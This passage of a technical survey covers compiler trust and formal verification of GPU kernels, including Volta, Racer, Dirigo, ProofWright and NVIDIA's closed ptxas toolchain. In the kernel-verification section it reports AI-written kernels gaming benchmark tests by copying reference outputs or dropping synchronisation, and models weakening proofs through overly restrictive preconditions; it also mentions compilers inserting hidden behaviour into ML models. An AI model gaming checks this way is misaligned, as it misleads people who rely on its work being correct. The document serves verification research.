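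Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" why reading source code can't solve this problem. Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program. The attacker also makes it insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself, and then deletes them from the source. Anyone who reads the source of the compiler or the login program finds nothing wrong, but the back door persists because people build each new compiler with the previous one. *ImpNet* (2022) showed that a tampered tensor compiler can also insert hidden behaviour into a machine-learning model.

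David A. Wheeler developed a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling. Let S be the compiler's source and A the suspect executable, which supposedly came from compiling S with itself. The test uses a second, independent compiler T:

1. Compile S with T. The result, A₁, should behave like A, but its bits will differ because T generates different code.
2. Compile S with A₁ to get A₂.
3. Compare A₂ with A, bit for bit.

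If A has not been tampered with, A and A₁ implement the same source, so they must produce the same output when they compile S. A difference points to tampering or to an accidental variation in how the two were built. If the outputs match bit for bit, A corresponds to its source unless T contains a matching manipulation. T doesn't have to be fast or free of all bugs. Wheeler successfully applied the test to GCC, a widely used compiler. The test can't reveal malicious code openly present in S.

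Reproducible builds address a more ordinary risk, that someone tampers with a program on the server that builds it. Developers remove timestamps, random file orders and other sources of variation so that the same source and tools always produce the same bits. Independent parties can then rebuild the program and compare cryptographic hashes. But if they all use the same corrupted compiler, their results will match and still be wrong, so diverse double-compiling is a useful addition.

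Users can check the proof checker itself by running several independently written checkers on the same proof. A more thorough solution is Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light that has been proved correct down to machine code using CakeML. That proof relies on another proof assistant, so some trust is still needed, but an attacker would have to compromise both assistants in compatible ways. Outsiders can't apply diverse double-compiling or reproducible builds to ptxas, because both methods need source code that NVIDIA doesn't publish.

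## Proving GPU kernels correct

The proofs about ATL and LLVM concern programs that run one step at a time. A GPU kernel runs thousands of threads at once, and its result can depend on which thread reaches a memory cell first. There are too many possible orders to check them all, since even two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

The number of kernels that need checking is also growing because language models now write them. KernelBench, the standard benchmark for this task, gives a model a PyTorch program and asks for a faster version in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs. It accepts the new kernel if its outputs match the original program's on random inputs, within a tolerance. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) points out that models can pass such tests by copying the original program's output or by removing synchronisation that the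 threads need.

### Races, deadlocks and the memory model

A GPU divides a kernel's threads into blocks, typically of 128 to 1,024 threads, and each block into warps of 32. The threads of one block can exchange data through shared memory, which is small and fast. All blocks can use the much larger global memory.

A *data race* occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing in the program determines which access comes first. Programmers prevent races with barriers, where each thread waits until the others have arrived. Barriers can cause a *deadlock*, in which threads wait for each other and none can continue. This can happen, for instance, when two threads wait for each other at different barriers.

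A *memory model* is a set of rules that determines which stored values a read may return. Programs need such rules because compilers and chips may reorder memory accesses. Koska, Koska and Koska (2026), in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*, illustrate the rules for PTX with two threads and a memory cell x that initially contains 0:

1. Thread 0 stores 1 in x.
2. Both threads wait at a barrier.
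3. Thread 1 reads x.

Thread 0 performs the store before it arrives at the barrier, and thread 1 departs from the barrier before it reads. Thread 0's arrival "synchronizes with" thread 1's departure, so the store comes causally before the read. Under the memory model, a read cannot return a value older than such a store, so thread 1 must read 1. Without the barrier, the program has a race and thread 1 could also read 0, even if it read 1 in every test.

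Early verification tools concentrated on races and misplaced barriers. According to *Contract-Based General-Purpose GPU Programming* (2014), PUG translates a kernel's possible executions into logical formulas and uses an SMT solver to rule out both faults. GPUVerify, from 2012, proves that a kernel has no races or barrier divergence, where only some of a block's threads reach a barrier, but the kernel can still compute the wrong function.

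### How Volta gets by with one schedule

Volta, the equivalence checker by Driscoll and colleagues, compares the results of two kernels over the real numbers. It requires the number of threads and the size of every tensor in advance. It must also work out every branch and memory address for each thread without knowing the tensors' contents. A kernel may skip the upper half of a matrix, because that depends only on positions, but it may not sort a list, because its branches or addresses would then depend on the values. Volta rejects kernels that break these rules.

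The restrictions reduce each thread's program to a fixed list of instructions in which only the tensor entries are unknown. Volta then executes both kernels symbolically, with symbols such as x₁ in place of numbers, so that adding x₁ and x₂ produces the expression x₁ + x₂. It proceeds as follows:

1. It runs one thread until the thread finishes or reaches a barrier, and then moves on to the next.
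2. It records which threads have read or written each memory cell since they last synchronised, and reports a race if two accesses conflict.
3. It opens a barrier when all the required threads have arrived. If every unfinished thread is waiting and no barrier can open, it reports a deadlock.
4. At the end, it compares the two expressions for each output entry.

This covers only one of the possible schedules, but a theorem called *confluence* shows that checking one is enough. If the run finishes without a race or deadlock, every other schedule produces the same expressions. Two steps by different threads can be swapped without affecting the result unless they access the same cell and at least one of them writes, which Volta would already have reported as a race. So if two threads could each move next, either order leads to the same state, and repeating this argument shows that any two complete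 schedules end in the same state. Driscoll and colleagues checked the proof of confluence in the proof assistant Agda. They also proved that every race Volta reports can really happen.

### Two softmax kernels for three numbers

Take softmax for a row of three numbers. In the naive kernel, thread j stores exp(xⱼ) in shared memory, waits at a barrier, adds up the three stored values and divides. Its first output is

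y₁ = exp(x₁) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + exp(x₃))

If the programmer forgets the barrier, a thread can read a value before another thread has stored it, and Volta reports a race.

In the online kernel from FlashAttention, the running maximum m and the running denominator d take these values:

m₁ = x₁ and d₁ = 1

m₂ = max(x₁, x₂) and d₂ = exp(x₁ − m₂) + exp(x₂ − m₂)

m₃ = max(m₂, x₃) and d₃ = d₂ · exp(m₂ − m₃) + exp(x₃ − m₃)

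Multiplying out the last line cancels m₂ and leaves

d₃ = exp(x₁ − m₃) + exp(x₂ − m₃) + exp(x₃ − m₃)

The kernel's first output is exp(x₁ − m₃) / d₃. To compare this fraction with the naive one, we multiply each numerator by the other denominator. Both products expand to

exp(2x₁ − m₃) + exp(x₁ + x₂ − m₃) + exp(x₁ + x₃ − m₃)

so the outputs are equal. The argument never uses the fact that m₃ is a maximum, which means that Volta can treat it as one more unknown. If a faulty kernel left out the correction exp(m₂ − m₃), the exponents would not match. A test could miss this fault, because the correction equals 1 whenever x₃ is not the largest of the three numbers.

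In general, Volta has to decide whether a sum of the form

p₁(x) · exp(h₁(x)) + … + pₖ(x) · exp(hₖ(x))

is zero for every x, where each p and h is a polynomial and no two of the exponents differ only by a constant. Driscoll and colleagues proved that this happens only if every p is zero. With one variable, one can divide the sum by the exponential that grows fastest. As x increases, all the other terms shrink to zero, so the remaining polynomial must also approach zero, and only the zero polynomial does that. Removing this term and repeating the argument eliminates the rest. Sums with several variables reduce to this case.

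Volta therefore only needs to multiply everything out, collect the terms with equal exponents and check whether their coefficients cancel. For expressions of this form, the method always gives the right answer. The theorem doesn't cover exponentials inside other exponentials, such as a softmax of a softmax. On the ordinary FlashAttention kernels, the general-purpose SMT solver Z3 stopped without an answer after three seconds. When Driscoll and colleagues added the rule exp(a) · exp(b) = exp(a + b), Z3 ran for more than five minutes and still found no answer.

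### What Volta verified

Driscoll and colleagues tested Volta on kernels written by people, language models and a compiler. These included several versions of FlashAttention and the matrix-product kernels from a well-known tutorial, which rise from 1% to 95% of the speed of NVIDIA's cuBLAS. They also included a convolution that a language model had optimised over 13 rounds and three matrix products written by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Volta took longest to decide whether the expressions were equal for the FlashAttention kernels, at about 154 seconds, plus a few seconds to execute them symbolically.

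Volta rejected three of the seven kernels in a widely cited tutorial on parallel sums. Those kernels rely on the threads of a warp running in lockstep, which later versions of CUDA no longer guarantee. In the AI-written convolution, Volta found reads past the end of an array. A program in which 64 threads read from an array of 48 numbers, and the last 16 threads never use what they read, reproduces the fault. NVIDIA's checking tool, Compute Sanitizer, did not detect it. The program gives correct results on current GPUs but may not on future ones.

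A successful comparison applies only to the tensor sizes in the test. Volta also compares only the first block of each kernel and assumes the remaining blocks behave the same way. Because it analyses PTX, it can catch errors that a compiler introduced into the optimised kernel, unless the same miscompilation also affects the reference.

### Bugs in kernels that had passed their tests

*RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) applies the same approach to entire kernel launches. The tool executes all blocks and can follow data from one launch to the next. It supports asynchronous copies, which move data while the threads continue working. It also supports atomic additions, as long as no thread uses the intermediate totals.

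To save time, Racer looks for output entries whose expressions differ only in the names of their inputs. In a matrix product, for example, every entry is the product of a row and a column, so renaming the inputs turns a proof for one entry into a proof for another. For one attention kernel, 16 proofs covered 8,192 output entries, and the check took 71 seconds. Checking every entry separately had not finished after ten minutes.

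Vu and Tan checked 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source repositories and found 82 bugs, of which 76 were new. By the time of the paper, 41 of the new bugs had been confirmed. The table groups all 82 by the main reason tests can miss them.

| Why tests can miss the bug | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It needs a rare input value | 7 | a function keeps an input exactly equal to a threshold when it should return 0 |
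| It depends on old memory contents or untested settings | 11 | a kernel adds its result to whatever the output cell contained before |
| It damages memory outside the output | 6 | a kernel writes 4,096 results into a tensor with 64 entries |
| The error is smaller than the tolerance | 6 | a formula adds a small constant instead of subtracting it |
| Other gaps in testing, races and invalid reads | 52 | a kernel combines the wrong pairs of numbers |

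The wrong formula comes from a kernel that recovers a variance v from the stored value r = 1/√(v + ε). The kernel should compute 1/r² − ε, but it computes 1/r² + ε, which equals v + 2ε. For v = 1 and ε = 0.00001, it returns 1.00002. A test that allows for rounding will accept this result, but comparing the symbolic expressions shows that they differ by exactly 2ε.

Vu and Tan estimate that even testing every possible tensor input would detect only 47 of the 82 bugs, because it would miss races, stray writes and errors below the tolerance. Compute Sanitizer detected 18 and Volta detected 9. In 41 cases, Volta stopped at an instruction it didn't support. The comparison doesn't measure how many bugs Racer misses, since it includes only bugs that Racer helped to find.

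Racer proved 1,698 kernels (70.5%) equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration and found no possible bugs in the others. It could not execute 499 kernels, in some cases because their addresses depended on data. An equivalence proof shows that a kernel is correct only if its reference is correct, and language models drafted many of the references.

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) examines AI-written kernels. Its tool, Dirigo, checks one output entry for every possible input, whereas a conventional test checks every output entry for one input. Dirigo compares the kernel directly with the original PyTorch operations. It starts with a single symbolic thread that represents all the real ones and splits it only where the code treats some threads differently. Half of the kernels needed at most three symbolic threads, although a launch can involve millions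 of real ones.

One program in the study computes a convolution, takes minimums, adds them up in columns and applies GELU, which is almost zero for very negative inputs. A loop in the kernel stops one step early, so it adds up only half of each column. With the benchmark's random inputs, the full sum and the half sum are both so negative that GELU gives nearly the same output for each. In 400,000 samples the difference never exceeded 0.0005, far below the tolerance of 0.01. Dirigo's solver can find inputs that make the sums larger, and then the two outputs clearly differ.

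Biberstein and colleagues applied Dirigo to 6,988 AI-written programs that had passed KernelBench's test and found that 600 (8.6%) were wrong. Of these, 374 broke rules of GPU programming, for example through races or invalid reads, and 226 computed wrong results. For each of those 226, Dirigo produced an input on which the real program failed. It exposed 218 of them with the first output entry it checked. Compute Sanitizer reported a problem in only 295 of the 600.

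Programs in which Dirigo found no bug may still be incorrect. It checked at least five output entries in each of 3,341 such programs, but it ran out of time on 1,175 others and did not support features used in another 1,872. Biberstein and colleagues proved 1,646 programs equivalent at every output entry, but they estimate that doing the same for the slowest of the others would take seven years. The dataset also contains many similar solutions to the same 100 tasks, so the 8.6% figure may not apply to AI-written kernels in general.

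### Language models that write contracts and proofs

Symbolic checkers need fixed tensor sizes. A contract can cover all sizes that satisfy a stated condition, but someone has to write the contract. VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, uses contracts based on permissions. Each memory cell has a total permission of 1. A thread needs the full permission to write to the cell and any positive fraction to read it. If the contract gives thread i full permission for cell C[i], no other thread can access that cell, so a race on it is impossible.

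In Chatterjee and colleagues' system, ProofWright, a language model writes these contracts and revises them until VerCors accepts the kernel. ProofWright proved that 74% of the kernels for KernelBench's simplest tasks had no races or invalid memory accesses, taking about three minutes per kernel on average. For 14% of the tasks, it also used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that the kernel computed the intended function. Those kernels apply a simple operation to each element separately.

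One kernel in *ProofWright* processes numbers in groups of four and handles the leftovers separately. With six numbers and one thread per block, the first block writes the fifth and sixth numbers as leftovers, and the second block writes the sixth again, which is a race. In the code as printed, this can happen only if a block has one or two threads, because with more threads the second block starts past the end of the array. Realistic launches therefore avoid this race, but a proof for every block size must fail unless the contract excludes blocks of one or two threads.

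*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) points out that ProofWright relies on a language model to translate the kernel into Rocq. If the translation is wrong, Rocq may accept a valid proof about a different program. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that their system will never verify an incorrect program, on the grounds that VerCors or Rocq would reject a false contract or proof.

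Browne and colleagues replace this step with ordinary translation software, which turns both the PyTorch program and the CUDA kernel into Lean. They then try to prove the two equal for 32-bit floating-point numbers. Lean treats functions such as the exponential as unknown, so the proof cannot replace

exp(x) / (1 + exp(x)) with 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

although these are equal over the real numbers. For x = 100, the exponential on the left overflows to infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN, while the right side gives 1. Volta would accept this replacement.

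Like bit-for-bit equality, this standard rules out most reordered sums, which is acceptable here because Browne and colleagues were not trying to produce fast kernels. The translation into Lean also turns the parallel kernel into a sequential program. This is valid only if the kernel has no races, which VerCors has to prove separately. An SMT solver's answers and the translation from CUDA remain in the trusted computing base.

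GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 each worked on 30 KernelBench problems, with up to five valid attempts per problem. On an ordinary workstation without a GPU, the GPT-5.6 Terra run took about 14 hours (28 minutes per problem) and the Claude Opus 5 run took about 9 hours (18 minutes per problem).

In Kuiper, another system from 2026, programmers write the kernel and its proof together in F*, a language that supports proofs. According to *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (2026), Kuiper can prove that a kernel gives correct results and has no races, but not that it is free of deadlocks. The programmer must write the proof for the fully optimised kernel, which is usually much harder to reason about than a simple one. *KernelArmor* (2026) reports that AI agents have used Kuiper to implement all 100 of KernelBench's simplest tasks. The KernelArmor tool checks existing CUDA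 kernels for memory errors and races, and leaves numerical results to other tools.

*LARK* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to verify AI-written kernels in exact arithmetic. The system rejects atomic operations, asynchronous copies and bfloat16 numbers, all of which are common in fast kernels. *SentryWard* (2026) addresses warp-specialised kernels, in which different warps do different jobs.

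### A model of PTX in Lean

Koska and colleagues define in Lean what a PTX program may do, then prove theorems about particular kernels. This more general approach allows data-dependent branches and addresses, which Volta rejects.

The definition gives each thread an *oracle*, a list that supplies every value the thread receives from outside, such as the result of a read. Once the oracle is fixed, the thread's behaviour is determined. The oracle may contain any values, but the model discards every execution in which they are inconsistent with the memory rules. In the earlier example with two threads, the oracle might supply 0, 1 or 7 for thread 1's read. The model excludes 7 because no thread stored it, and 0 because the barrier places the store of 1 before the read, so the read must return 1.

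A correctness theorem then has the following form:

for every launch that meets the preconditions, every consistent execution in which all threads finish leaves the specified output in memory.

This would be trivially true if an error in the model excluded every execution, so Koska and colleagues also prove that each permitted launch has at least one finished, consistent execution.

In one example, two threads divide work using a counter. Each thread adds 1 to the counter with an atomic operation, which returns the previous value. The thread that receives 0 stores 1 in x, and the thread that receives 1 stores 2 in y. Either thread may do either job, but the proof shows that the final values are always x = 1, y = 2 and a counter of 2. Volta and Racer reject programs of this kind, although large modern kernels often distribute work this way.

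| Kernel | PTX instructions | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling and shifting each element | 18 | 1,077 |
| Simple matrix product | 42 | 1,923 |
| Matrix product with Ampere tensor cores | 94 | 5,418 |
| Matrix product with Hopper tensor cores | 98 | 16,973 |
| FlashAttention | 67 | 2,045 |
| Mixture of experts, three launches | 120 | 5,722 |
| Work sharing through a counter | 15 | 876 |
| Total | 454 | 34,034 |

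A mixture-of-experts layer sends each token to one of several smaller networks, two in this example. The FlashAttention kernel uses one thread per output entry and no tensor cores, so it is much simpler than the production version. Koska and colleagues wrote all 454 instructions by hand because compilers produce PTX that is harder to reason about.

The theorems rely on a model that treats floating-point numbers as real numbers, and they assume that ptxas and the hardware implement PTX correctly. They don't prove that a kernel finishes, and a thread may wait in a loop for a signal that never comes. Koska and colleagues consider this less serious than a wrong result, since operators can notice a stalled kernel and restart it.

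Finally, the theorems assume that the kernel never performs an undefined operation, such as reading from a misaligned address. This is hard to prove. Suppose x and y both start at 0. Thread 0 reads x, performs an undefined operation if it gets 1, and then stores 1 in y. Thread 1 copies y to x. If thread 0 follows the written order, it reads x before it changes y, so it cannot get 1. But ptxas may move the store ahead of the read. Thread 1 can then copy the 1 into x before thread 0 reads x, causing thread 0 to perform the undefined operation. A proof would have to account for such rearrangements, and nobody outside NVIDIA knows exactly which ones ptxas may make.

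### What each method asks of its users

The sizes in the table are those for which a successful proof holds.

| Method | What the user supplies | What it proves | Sizes | Code level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | two kernels and their sizes | equal results over the reals, no races or deadlocks | one fixed set | PTX |
| Racer | two programs and their launch settings | equal results over the reals for all blocks | one fixed set | PTX |
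| Dirigo | two programs | equal results over the reals at each output entry checked | one fixed set | PyTorch and PTX |
| ProofWright | a PyTorch program and a CUDA kernel | memory safety and no races, plus correct results for simple kernels | all that the contract allows | CUDA |
| Browne and colleagues | a PyTorch program | equal 32-bit results, memory safety and no races | all that the preconditions allow | CUDA |
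| Kuiper | a specification, a kernel and a proof | correct results and no races | all that the specification allows | language similar to CUDA |
| Koska and colleagues | a specification, preconditions and a proof | correct results over the reals if the kernel finishes | all that the preconditions allow | PTX |

The symbolic checkers suit developers who want to find bugs quickly, because they need no proof from the user and often return a failing input. Contracts and proofs are better for a kernel that has to work for many sizes. Proofs about CUDA source leave the compiler that produces PTX unchecked, while proofs about PTX do not depend on it.

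### Do AI-written proofs make verification affordable?

Koska and colleagues needed about 75 lines of proof per instruction. At that rate, few companies would pay people to verify kernels that they expect to replace within months. AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, helped write the proofs and the Lean model. The researchers reviewed the model, the kernels and the specifications themselves, and relied on Lean to check the proofs. Readers have to trust the specifications, the software that reads PTX, Lean's core, and 2,629 lines of definitions, but not the 34,034 lines of proof or the systems that helped write them.

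Tegmark and Omohundro propose this division of labour, in which AI finds proofs and a small program checks them. It suits GPU kernels particularly well. Vu and Tan observe that a few dozen operators account for nearly all of a language model's computation, but developers rewrite them for each new chip, number format and workload. People could write one specification of softmax, and AI systems could prove that each new softmax kernel meets it.

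The main danger is that a model may make its task easier by restricting what it has to prove. If the contract for the kernel with leftovers required the number of elements to be a multiple of four, there would be no leftovers and no race, and the kernel would pass but still fail on six elements. Browne and colleagues instruct their model to choose the weakest reasonable preconditions, but cannot ensure that it does. Someone must therefore review the preconditions, and the software that launches the kernel must enforce them.

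The available evidence also comes mostly from small or simple kernels. Proofs take much more effort when kernels use the features that make them fast. Koska and colleagues needed about 31 lines of proof per instruction for their simple FlashAttention kernel, but about 173 for the matrix product on Hopper's tensor cores. They don't report how much time or computing the proofs required. AI has clearly made it easier to prove simple kernels correct, but nobody has yet shown that this extends to the optimised kernels on which companies spend most of their computing budgets.

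## The closed assembler, instruction set and kernel libraries

The proofs about GPU kernels stop at PTX. Koska and colleagues have to assume claim C5, that ptxas translates PTX correctly into SASS, and no other tool that checks kernels at the PTX level proves it. Even less is proved about the kernels in NVIDIA's own libraries, because outsiders usually get only the machine code.

### What ptxas does

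*CuAsmRL* (He and Yoneki, 2025) describes ptxas as the only way to get from PTX to SASS. Unlike a traditional assembler, which replaces each written instruction with its binary code, ptxas is an optimising compiler and may turn one PTX instruction into several. For example, Xie and Su found that an approximate sine becomes a multiplication by 1/(2π) followed by an instruction for the special-function circuit. The compiler may also merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once, unless the PTX code specifies the rounding.

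PTX allows unlimited registers, while a SASS thread has at most 255 for general use, so ptxas has to decide which values share a register and which go to memory. If it assigns one register to two values that are needed at the same time, the second overwrites the first. ptxas also reorders instructions so that the chip can calculate while it waits for data.

Finally, ptxas sets the timing of instructions. Many processors hold an instruction back until its inputs are ready, but according to He and Yoneki, NVIDIA's GPUs have left this job to the compiler since the Kepler generation. In current GPUs, 23 of the 128 bits in each SASS instruction form a control code. This code includes the stall count, the number of cycles to wait before the same warp issues its next instruction. Loads from memory take an unpredictable time, so their control code specifies a marker that a later instruction must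 wait for.

Suppose a register contains 2, one instruction adds 1 to it, and the next doubles the result. The answer should be 6, but if the second instruction starts too early, it reads the old value and returns 4. One developer's open-source tool, *basalt*, looks for such errors in machine code for NVIDIA's consumer Blackwell GPUs. In the developer's measurements on an RTX 5070 Ti, dependent instructions needed a stall count of at least 4 between them, and counts of 1 to 3 silently gave wrong answers. PTX has no stall counts, so a proof about the PTX program would remain valid even if the chip returned the wrong answer.

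There is little public evidence about how often ptxas produces wrong code. In 2015, Christopher Lidbury and colleagues at Imperial College London ran random programs on 21 combinations of device and OpenCL compiler, including NVIDIA's, and found many miscompilations in commercial products. But they tested the whole chain at once, so their results don't show which closed stage caused a fault.

*basalt* reports no timing errors in 2,762 kernels that NVIDIA ships, after checking about 10.2 million dependencies between instructions. The first run reported 6,593 errors in 250 kernels, and a later run on more libraries reported 940. The developer traced all of them to the tool's own model of the hardware and made 13 corrections. The project treats any disagreement with NVIDIA's compiler as its own mistake until proven otherwise, so a correction could have hidden a real fault, which weakens the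 evidence that the kernels are free of timing errors. The tool did detect all 233 schedules that the developer had broken on purpose, so it can find this kind of error.

### Machine code that changes after approval

An application can contain SASS for particular GPUs, PTX, or both. Valpey and colleagues explain that if the driver finds no SASS for the computer's GPU, it compiles the PTX when the program runs. According to NVIDIA's manual, PTX is meant to be a stable instruction set that spans several GPU generations, so a program can run on a chip that didn't exist when its developer compiled it.

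For anyone who approves programs, this means the files on disk don't determine the machine code. The driver caches the machine code it generates but discards it after an upgrade, and the new driver may compile the same PTX differently. Moving to a new GPU also changes the machine code and sometimes the arithmetic. For example, one matrix instruction uses tensor cores on Volta but not on Ampere.

A developer can avoid this by shipping SASS for the exact GPU and telling the driver not to compile PTX. The approval can then refer to the final bytes, identified by a cryptographic hash. This is harder with torch.compile, which generates kernels while a model runs. The Triton compiler also comes with its own copy of ptxas, so one computer may contain several versions of ptxas.

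Other software can alter the code after ptxas has finished. *Dissecting an Unexplored SASS Control-Code Field* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrapper that intercepts each call to ptxas and modifies the resulting machine code. The wrapper edited between 348,000 and 400,000 instructions in vLLM, depending on the GPU, without changes to the source or the build scripts. The edits were meant to make the code faster, and all 10,267 unit tests gave the same results as before. An attacker could alter the code at the same point, which is another reason to approve the final bytes rather than the PTX.

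### Matrix products without source code

When PyTorch hands a matrix product to cuBLAS, the tensor compiler doesn't generate any code for it. cuBLAS contains many precompiled kernels and chooses one according to the shapes, the number format and the GPU. cuDNN does the same for convolutions and other neural-network operations. NVIDIA doesn't publish the rules for this choice. It guarantees that cuBLAS results will be bit-identical from run to run only for the same library version, on GPUs with the same architecture and number of multiprocessors. The guarantee doesn't cover programs that run several CUDA streams at once, because cuBLAS may then pick different kernels.

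Neither library comes with a formal specification, but this is a small obstacle for a matrix product because anyone can write down its formula over the real numbers, though only NVIDIA could say which roundings it considers correct. A formula for the output also leaves out what the kernel does to other memory. NVIDIA's release notes for CUDA 12 describe a bug of this kind in cuBLAS, since fixed. A product that summed over an axis of length 1, combined with certain steps of the gradient calculation, could access memory outside the area reserved for it.

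The libraries also contain machine code that the public compiler never produces. Wang and colleagues examined 25,806 binary files from NVIDIA's libraries and from ordinary programs such as PyTorch and vLLM. In NVIDIA's libraries, a mark they call EXEMPT appeared 503,175 times in a three-bit field of the control code. The mark never appeared in code from nvcc, NVIDIA's CUDA compiler, and programmers can't request it through either CUDA or PTX.

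In a test of what the mark does, one warp reached a barrier 1,081 cycles before another. Without the mark, the first warp's next load waited until cycle 1,083, just after the second warp arrived. With the mark, the load started at cycle 39, while the barrier was still closed. Starting early saves time and is harmless if no other warp writes to that address. If another warp writes there before reaching the barrier, the marked load can return the old value, an error the barrier was supposed to prevent.

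About 60% of the marks in NVIDIA's libraries are on instructions that load and store data, where a misplaced mark could cause such a race. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA has misplaced any, but a proof that nvcc and ptxas are correct would not cover these kernels, because they contain marks that those compilers don't emit for users. A developer who wants a proof can avoid the libraries by using open kernels, such as those in NVIDIA's CUTLASS collection. That would leave ptxas as the only closed compiler between the kernel and the chip.

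### What "unverifiable" can mean

People who call this part of the stack unverifiable may have any of four obstacles in mind, and each blocks something different.

The lack of source code rules out a proof of ptxas for all programs, but outsiders can still compare its input with its output, as researchers did with the compiler GCC for the operating-system kernel seL4. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein took machine code that an unmodified copy of GCC had produced from about 9,500 lines of C. They used a formal model of the ARM instruction set to turn the machine code into logical formulas, did the same for the C code, and used SMT solvers to show that the machine code did only what the C code allowed. The proof didn't use GCC's source code, although it is public. The method handled every function covered by seL4's earlier proofs at GCC's first optimisation level, and most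 of them at the second.

NVIDIA does not publish a specification of SASS, the instruction set that ptxas targets. The seL4 team could rely on a model of ARM's instruction set because ARM publishes detailed manuals and researchers had tested the model against real processors. NVIDIA's *CUDA Binary Utilities* describes tools that print SASS in readable form and lists the instructions for each architecture. However, *NVLift* (Wan, Tan and Tian, 2026) reports that this list only summarises each instruction and omits its format, use of operands and side effects. A user has both the PTX and the SASS for her own kernel, so the lack of a specification is the main difference between checking ptxas's output and checking GCC's in the seL4 proof.

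The 2024 version of NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit licence forbids users to reverse-engineer, decompile or disassemble any part of the toolkit. It also forbids them to do this to the toolkit's output in order to translate it for other companies' chips. Read literally, these terms allow a developer to disassemble her own kernel to check it, and NVIDIA supplies a tool for that, but they don't allow her to take apart ptxas or cuBLAS. The law can override such terms. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2021 that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors in it. It is less clear whether a buyer may decompile a program to find out if it has errors. Researchers regularly publish analyses of SASS, so the licence seems less likely to deter them than a company that wants to sell verification.

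Even NVIDIA would struggle to prove all of ptxas correct. *Instruction Selection*, part of an unofficial analysis of version 13.0, numbers the compiler's phases up to at least 122, and verified compilers have so far needed a separate proof for each pass. *SASS Instruction Encoding*, from the same analysis, counts about 4,000 functions that only pack instructions into bits. Validating the output is a much smaller task, because a single kernel typically has at most several thousand SASS instructions. The libraries are enormous, though. Wan and colleagues counted about 90 million instructions for a single GPU generation in 18 of NVIDIA's libraries.

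NVIDIA could remove the first three obstacles by publishing documents or changing its terms. It could also give auditors confidential access, though everyone else would then have to trust the auditors. The fourth obstacle is the effort required, and translation validation already avoids most of it. Nothing about ptxas makes it unverifiable in principle. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so any validator will fail on some correct kernels, but this is equally true of open compilers.

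### Learning the encoding

Outsiders have made the most progress on how SASS instructions are encoded in binary. NVIDIA provides a disassembler, which turns machine code into text, but no public assembler to do the reverse. *Decoding CUDA Binary* (Hayes, Hua and colleagues, 2019) presents a systematic way to work out the encodings and generate assemblers from them.

*Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra* (Gai, 2026) does this for recent data-centre GPUs with a tool called F2Asm. The tool learns from disassembled instructions paired with their original 128 bits. For instructions of the same form, changing a given bit of a register number or constant always flips the same bits in the encoding. The tool can therefore combine known examples using exclusive or (⊕), which puts a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ.

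In a simplified example, the operands 1000 have the encoding 10100101, and 0110 has 11111001. The tool has never seen 1110, but 1110 = 1000 ⊕ 0110, so its encoding must be

10100101 ⊕ 11111001 = 01011100

If no known example has a 1 in the last place, the tool cannot construct 1001 and does not encode it. Guessing would be worse, because a wrong guess could produce a valid instruction that does something else.

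F2Asm disassembled and reassembled 3,225 binary files for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, and all 3.4 billion bytes of executable code matched the originals. The tool had learned from the same files, so this shows that its rules are consistent and complete for them, but not that it can encode every instruction. When Gai tried the Rubin version on 28 files from two other sources, it supported 81.5% of the instructions from one source and 85.4% from the other, and fully supported only four files. After learning from the other 24, it reproduced them too.

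The exact match also depends on copying, because F2Asm takes the timing fields from its input instead of computing them. NVIDIA's disassembler sometimes prints the same text for instructions with different bits, and F2Asm then uses the original bits. In one synchronisation instruction, it preserved two such bits whose purpose its developers didn't know. These bits are in the field where Wang and colleagues found the EXEMPT mark.

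Other projects use data from NVIDIA's tools. *Automated Instruction Encoding Synthesis for Modern GPU ISA Compression* (2026) builds a machine-readable description of the instruction formats from text inside the disassembler. In *EoSS*, Avalos and Rogers extract instruction specifications from NVIDIA's tools, generate valid encodings, and run them on real GPUs. Their framework covers seven architectures from Volta to Blackwell, with 443 to 1,239 executable instruction classes in each. The paper is due to appear at the ASPLOS conference in 2027.

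### From encoding to meaning

A proof needs the semantics of the instructions as well as their encoding, and even a perfect assembler can lack any information about what the instructions do. If NVIDIA built a chip with the codes for addition and subtraction swapped, and changed the names in the disassembler's output to match, F2Asm could learn the new encoding just as easily.

Wan and colleagues worked out the meaning of 47 instructions for the Turing generation. They started from PTX instructions with similar names and from earlier reverse engineering, then tested their guesses in NVIDIA's debugger. For an instruction thought to compute R7 × R0 + R4, a tester can pause the program, put 3, 5 and 2 into the registers, run that instruction and check that the result is 17. This quickly exposes a mix-up between inputs and outputs, but it can't rule out an exception for rare inputs, because three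 32-bit registers have 2⁹⁶ combinations of values.

The 47 instructions account for 88.39% of the instructions in the libraries that Wan and colleagues counted. But a kernel is covered only if all its instructions are, so the share of kernels covered could be much lower. Their tool NVLift translates SASS into LLVM's intermediate language, which existing tools can analyze. Of the 11 kernels that the team translated, five passed tests against a reference version, and the other six accessed invalid memory addresses.

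NVLift ignores the timing information on the grounds that scheduling is irrelevant to a program's meaning. That is reasonable for someone reading a kernel who assumes that ptxas scheduled it correctly. A validator for ptxas must check the scheduling, since a stall count that is too short changes the result.

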